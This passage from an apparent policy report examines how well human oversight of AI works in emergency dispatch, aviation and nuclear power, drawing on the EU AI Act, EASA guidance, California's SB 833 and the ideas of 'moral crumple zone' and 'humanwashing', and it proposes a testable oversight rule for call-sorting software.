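| Sorts calls by urgency and routes responders | High-risk |
| Listens to a call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk |
| Flags urgent calls in the queue, for a person to prioritise | High-risk |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and recommends where to send crews | High-risk |
| Interprets weather data to help commanders position crews before a likely fire | Listed use, but exempt |
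| Shows a commander where casualties are and their body temperature | Listed use, but exempt |
| Transcribes a call and picks out keywords | Not listed |
| Forecasts how wildfires might spread, with no link to dispatch | Not listed |

Software can still be classed as high-risk when a person makes the final decision. Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts would be high-risk, even though dispatchers could ignore them. Whether the high-risk duties apply depends mostly on the stage of automation. They cover software that judges urgency or selects a response, but not software that only gathers information.

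This is a sensible line, but it gives too little weight to the harm bad information can do. A wrong transcript can mislead a call-taker, and wrong ambulance positions brought down London's whole ambulance service in 1992. A commander who sees a casualty in the wrong place on a map may have no better way to check than the London dispatchers had.

Organisations that use Annex III systems to make or assist decisions about people must also tell those people that they are doing so. Seattle's fire department secretly used AI on medical calls, which a European service could not do once this duty applies.

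#### When the duties apply

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a high-risk system already in use on the starting date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. If such a system is intended for public authorities, its supplier and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design does not change. A public ambulance service that installs call-sorting software in 2027 may therefore have almost three years before the oversight duties apply.

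Under the amendment, suppliers and users of AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Overseers of high-risk systems will still need the "necessary" competence, which the Act does not define.

### Aviation

The Act's oversight duties do not apply directly to aircraft. Aviation law has to incorporate them, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting the rules. EASA (2026) sets out four levels of AI in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities.

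| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Does not interact with it directly |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Decides |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while cooperating with a person | Oversees |
| 3 | Carries out operations automatically | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

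The paper warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether a person can realistically perform the expected role in both normal and abnormal operations. Article 14 does not include this question, though a regulator could read it into the requirement that oversight be effective.

A human check can also reduce the evidence required for an AI tool. EASA proposes that a tool used by an approved organisation may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. The definition of "independently" is important because an engineer who sees the AI's answer before inspecting a part may not be independent of it, even if they check every answer.

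None of this is binding yet. EASA published detailed specifications for consultation in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal to apply them to each area of aviation was due in 2026. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance on level 3, where the person may be remote or absent. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September EASA was still moving towards requirements for each area.

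#### One pilot in cruise

EU rules require two pilots at the controls of commercial jets, and of other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to EASA. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) used interviews, a survey, earlier research and two simulator experiments to assess whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. It concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that it would be.

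A second pilot can notice the other pilot's closing eyes, sweating or illogical actions, and can ask what is wrong. Sensors are less accurate, and software that looks for illogical control inputs may detect nothing for a long time in cruise, when a pilot makes few inputs. The second pilot also checks the first one's work, and the researchers found no technology or procedure that makes up for losing that check.

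The sleeping pilot is a slow backup because grogginess after waking, known as sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. By comparison, Air France 447 hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected. The procedure in the simulator experiments barred pilots from acting or helping to make decisions for the first 15 minutes after waking, but in one experiment most participants found this rule hard to follow when something had gone wrong.

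The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in for a planned shift of up to two and a half hours. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet visits on average, and some medical conditions shorten that interval. A pilot who had to leave the seat would count as incapacitated while the other pilot was still waking up.

The study did not show that flying with one pilot in cruise is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, and the experiment on sleep inertia had few participants and found no effect on the crews' performance. Pilots already fly alone for shorter periods, because current guidance allows the other pilot to rest for up to 45 minutes and then recover for 20.

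EASA says those who want to remove the second pilot must first show that new cockpit technology improves safety in normal two-pilot flights. This lets airlines collect evidence about the technology while the second pilot is still there in case it fails.

### Nuclear power

The US nuclear regulator comes closest to testing whether people can do the job it relies on them to do. Its staff review the design of control rooms and procedures using NUREG-0711 (revision 3, 2012), a guide that is not itself law. The guide covers the whole process, starting with how the applicant divided functions between people and machines. The applicant has to identify the human actions that matter most for safety and analyse whether operators have time to complete them. Crews then work through normal and emergency scenarios in a simulator, and monitoring of human performance continues after the plant opens.

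Simulator tests with a few crews can reveal a bad design, but they can't prove that failures are rare. If eight crews all complete an action in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. So designers also need a generous margin between the time available and the time operators take.

Part 53, the US licensing framework for advanced reactors, sets requirements for operators according to whether the plant's safety depends on them. The version the commission proposed in October 2024 has a less demanding class for plants that can deal with accidents without human action. Operators at these plants work under a general licence, while operators at other plants need individual licences from the commission. Even plants in the less demanding class must have someone responsible for them at all times.

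This approach relaxes the human requirements only after the designer has shown that the plant is safe without human action. This keeps designers from using an operator to excuse a weak design. But as the closed valve example showed, a plant that needs no operator in an emergency may still depend on its maintenance crew.

### California's attempt to require approval

State Senator Jerry McNerney tried to require human oversight of AI in California's critical infrastructure, such as energy, transport and emergency services. His office's *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI* describes the bill, SB 833, as "putting a human in the loop".

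The bill became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The first version in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) stated an intention to prohibit AI from making or carrying out plans for critical infrastructure. A later version allowed AI but required a person to monitor it in real time and approve every action beforehand. The last version let an agency review the AI's actions periodically instead if its overseers decided that prior approval would be "substantially disruptive".

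The bill needed some exception, because nobody can approve each action of a system that acts within a fraction of a second to protect a power grid. But its exception applied to disruption in general, and AI is often most attractive where waiting for approval is disruptive. The bill required each agency to appoint at least one trained overseer but did not limit how many systems each overseer could monitor. It covered only state agencies, so it would not have applied to a city's 911 centre.

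The Senate passed SB 833 by 37 votes to 0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 833*, 2025), but the bill stalled in the Assembly. McNerney then introduced a narrower bill on electricity and gas utilities (DiFeliciantonio, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*, 2026). He had it moved to the inactive file on 28 May 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB1011*, 2026). A committee held SB 833 on 13 August, and neither bill became law before the session ended.

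### Presence without capacity

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin criticises both the EU Act and the California bill for requiring oversight without ensuring that people can do it. If a hospital buys an AI to find patterns in scans that doctors can't see, a law that requires a doctor to verify those patterns legally requires what Bainbridge called an "impossible task".

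The EU AI Act requires human overseers to have competence and authority, and it requires systems that people can oversee effectively. But it does not say how to show that a particular person has enough time, information and skill, so an organisation could formally comply with a human check that rarely works.

Htin analyses the problem using a formula that American courts use for negligence. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the loss L, or B < P × L. More precisely, the burden should be compared with the part of the expected loss that the precaution would prevent. In the earlier call-sorting example, supervision cost 6 units a call. With the weaker machine, a supervisor who caught 20% of errors would prevent an average loss of 16 units, so supervision would be a reasonable precaution. With the better machine, the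 same supervisor would prevent an average loss of only 4 units, so this comparison alone would not justify supervision.

#### The moral crumple zone

A person who can't prevent a failure may still take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, blaming the nearest human protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

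Htin applies the idea to the 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The software failed to classify her correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge.

The case fits only partly, because a driver watching the road might have braked, and streaming a show is hard to excuse. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a mostly reliable machine for hours, which people are known to do badly. A fair investigation would examine both the driver's conduct and Uber's decision to rely on the driver.

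#### Humanwashing

An organisation can also use a human's presence to make a system look safer than it is. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) names this practice after greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates its environmental record, and argues that "human in the loop" is misleading for most decision systems. A remotely controlled robot has a real loop, because information flows from the sensors to the operator and commands flow back to the motors. A person who approves an AI's decision about a benefit claim is not in such a loop, and the phrase doesn't specify what that person sees or can change.

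Some laws give organisations a reason to add a human who oversees decisions in name only. Wilson and colleagues point out that certain rights in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation could therefore try to avoid granting those rights by having an employee approve each decision. The EU's highest court limited this workaround in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

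The paper is an argument about language and does not measure how common humanwashing is. Wilson and colleagues propose surveys and observation to find out how often people override AI. They also suggest asking anyone who advertises a human in the loop what effect the human has and what evidence supports that.

### Accountability without accuracy

Having a named human can be worthwhile even if decisions get no more accurate, because a person can be held accountable in ways software can't. Someone whose mother was refused an ambulance can demand reasons from a person, and an inquest can question that person under oath. An employer can discipline them, and a professional body can take away their licence.

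A named human can also hear an appeal. Under the GDPR, people affected by certain fully automated decisions can contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The person hearing an appeal has fewer cases and more time than a real-time supervisor, and the person appealing may provide facts that the software never had. Evidence that people are poor at checking AI advice in real time therefore doesn't show that appeals are useless.

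These benefits are smaller in an emergency. An appeal comes too late for a patient in cardiac arrest, and holding a dispatcher responsible is fair only if the dispatcher could have changed the outcome. The manager who chose the software's threshold and the number of staff on the shift should often answer for a failure.

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, goes further, warning in a passage quoted by Wilson and colleagues that human oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes his alternative, institutional oversight, in which an agency would have to justify and evaluate a system, then submit it to democratic review and approval. This puts responsibility on people who have time to think and the power to refuse the system. Institutional oversight can't correct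 a wrong decision during a call, so a service that needs such corrections still has to show that its staff can make them.

### A requirement that can be tested

A testable rule would state specifically what the human can do, rather than only that "a human oversees the system." The table shows a possible rule for software that rates emergency calls by urgency. The numbers are only examples, since the right ones depend on how much harm each kind of error causes.

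| What the rule specifies | Example |
|---|---|
| Error to catch | The software rates a life-threatening call as non-urgent |
| Time | The call-taker corrects the rating within 60 seconds |
| Information | The call-taker hears the caller and does not rely on the AI's summary |
| Performance | Call-takers catch at least 90% of these errors and wrongly overrule no more than 2% of correct ratings |
| Workload | They meet both targets at the busiest hour with normal staffing |
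| Authority | They can change a rating without asking a manager |
| Fallback | Staff run the centre without the software during a drill |
| Responsibility | A named manager answers for the threshold, the staffing and the test results |

The service could test this by planting errors in simulated calls without telling staff which calls contain them. To show with 95% confidence that staff catch at least 90% of errors, it would need 29 planted errors with no misses, or 46 with one miss. It should spread the errors across many call-takers, because one excellent employee could otherwise make the whole shift look safe. It would have to repeat the test after any software update that changed the kinds of error staff must catch.

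The EU Act already provides some of the material for such checks, because it requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If the logs record the software's ratings and the call-takers' changes, an inspector could see how often call-takers overrule the software and compare a sample of the records with what happened to the patients.

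The rule also needs a consequence for failing the test. If staff catch too few errors, the service could reduce their workload, improve the display and test them again. Until they pass, the service should not count their check as a safeguard, and it should use the software only if it can show that the system is safe enough without that check.
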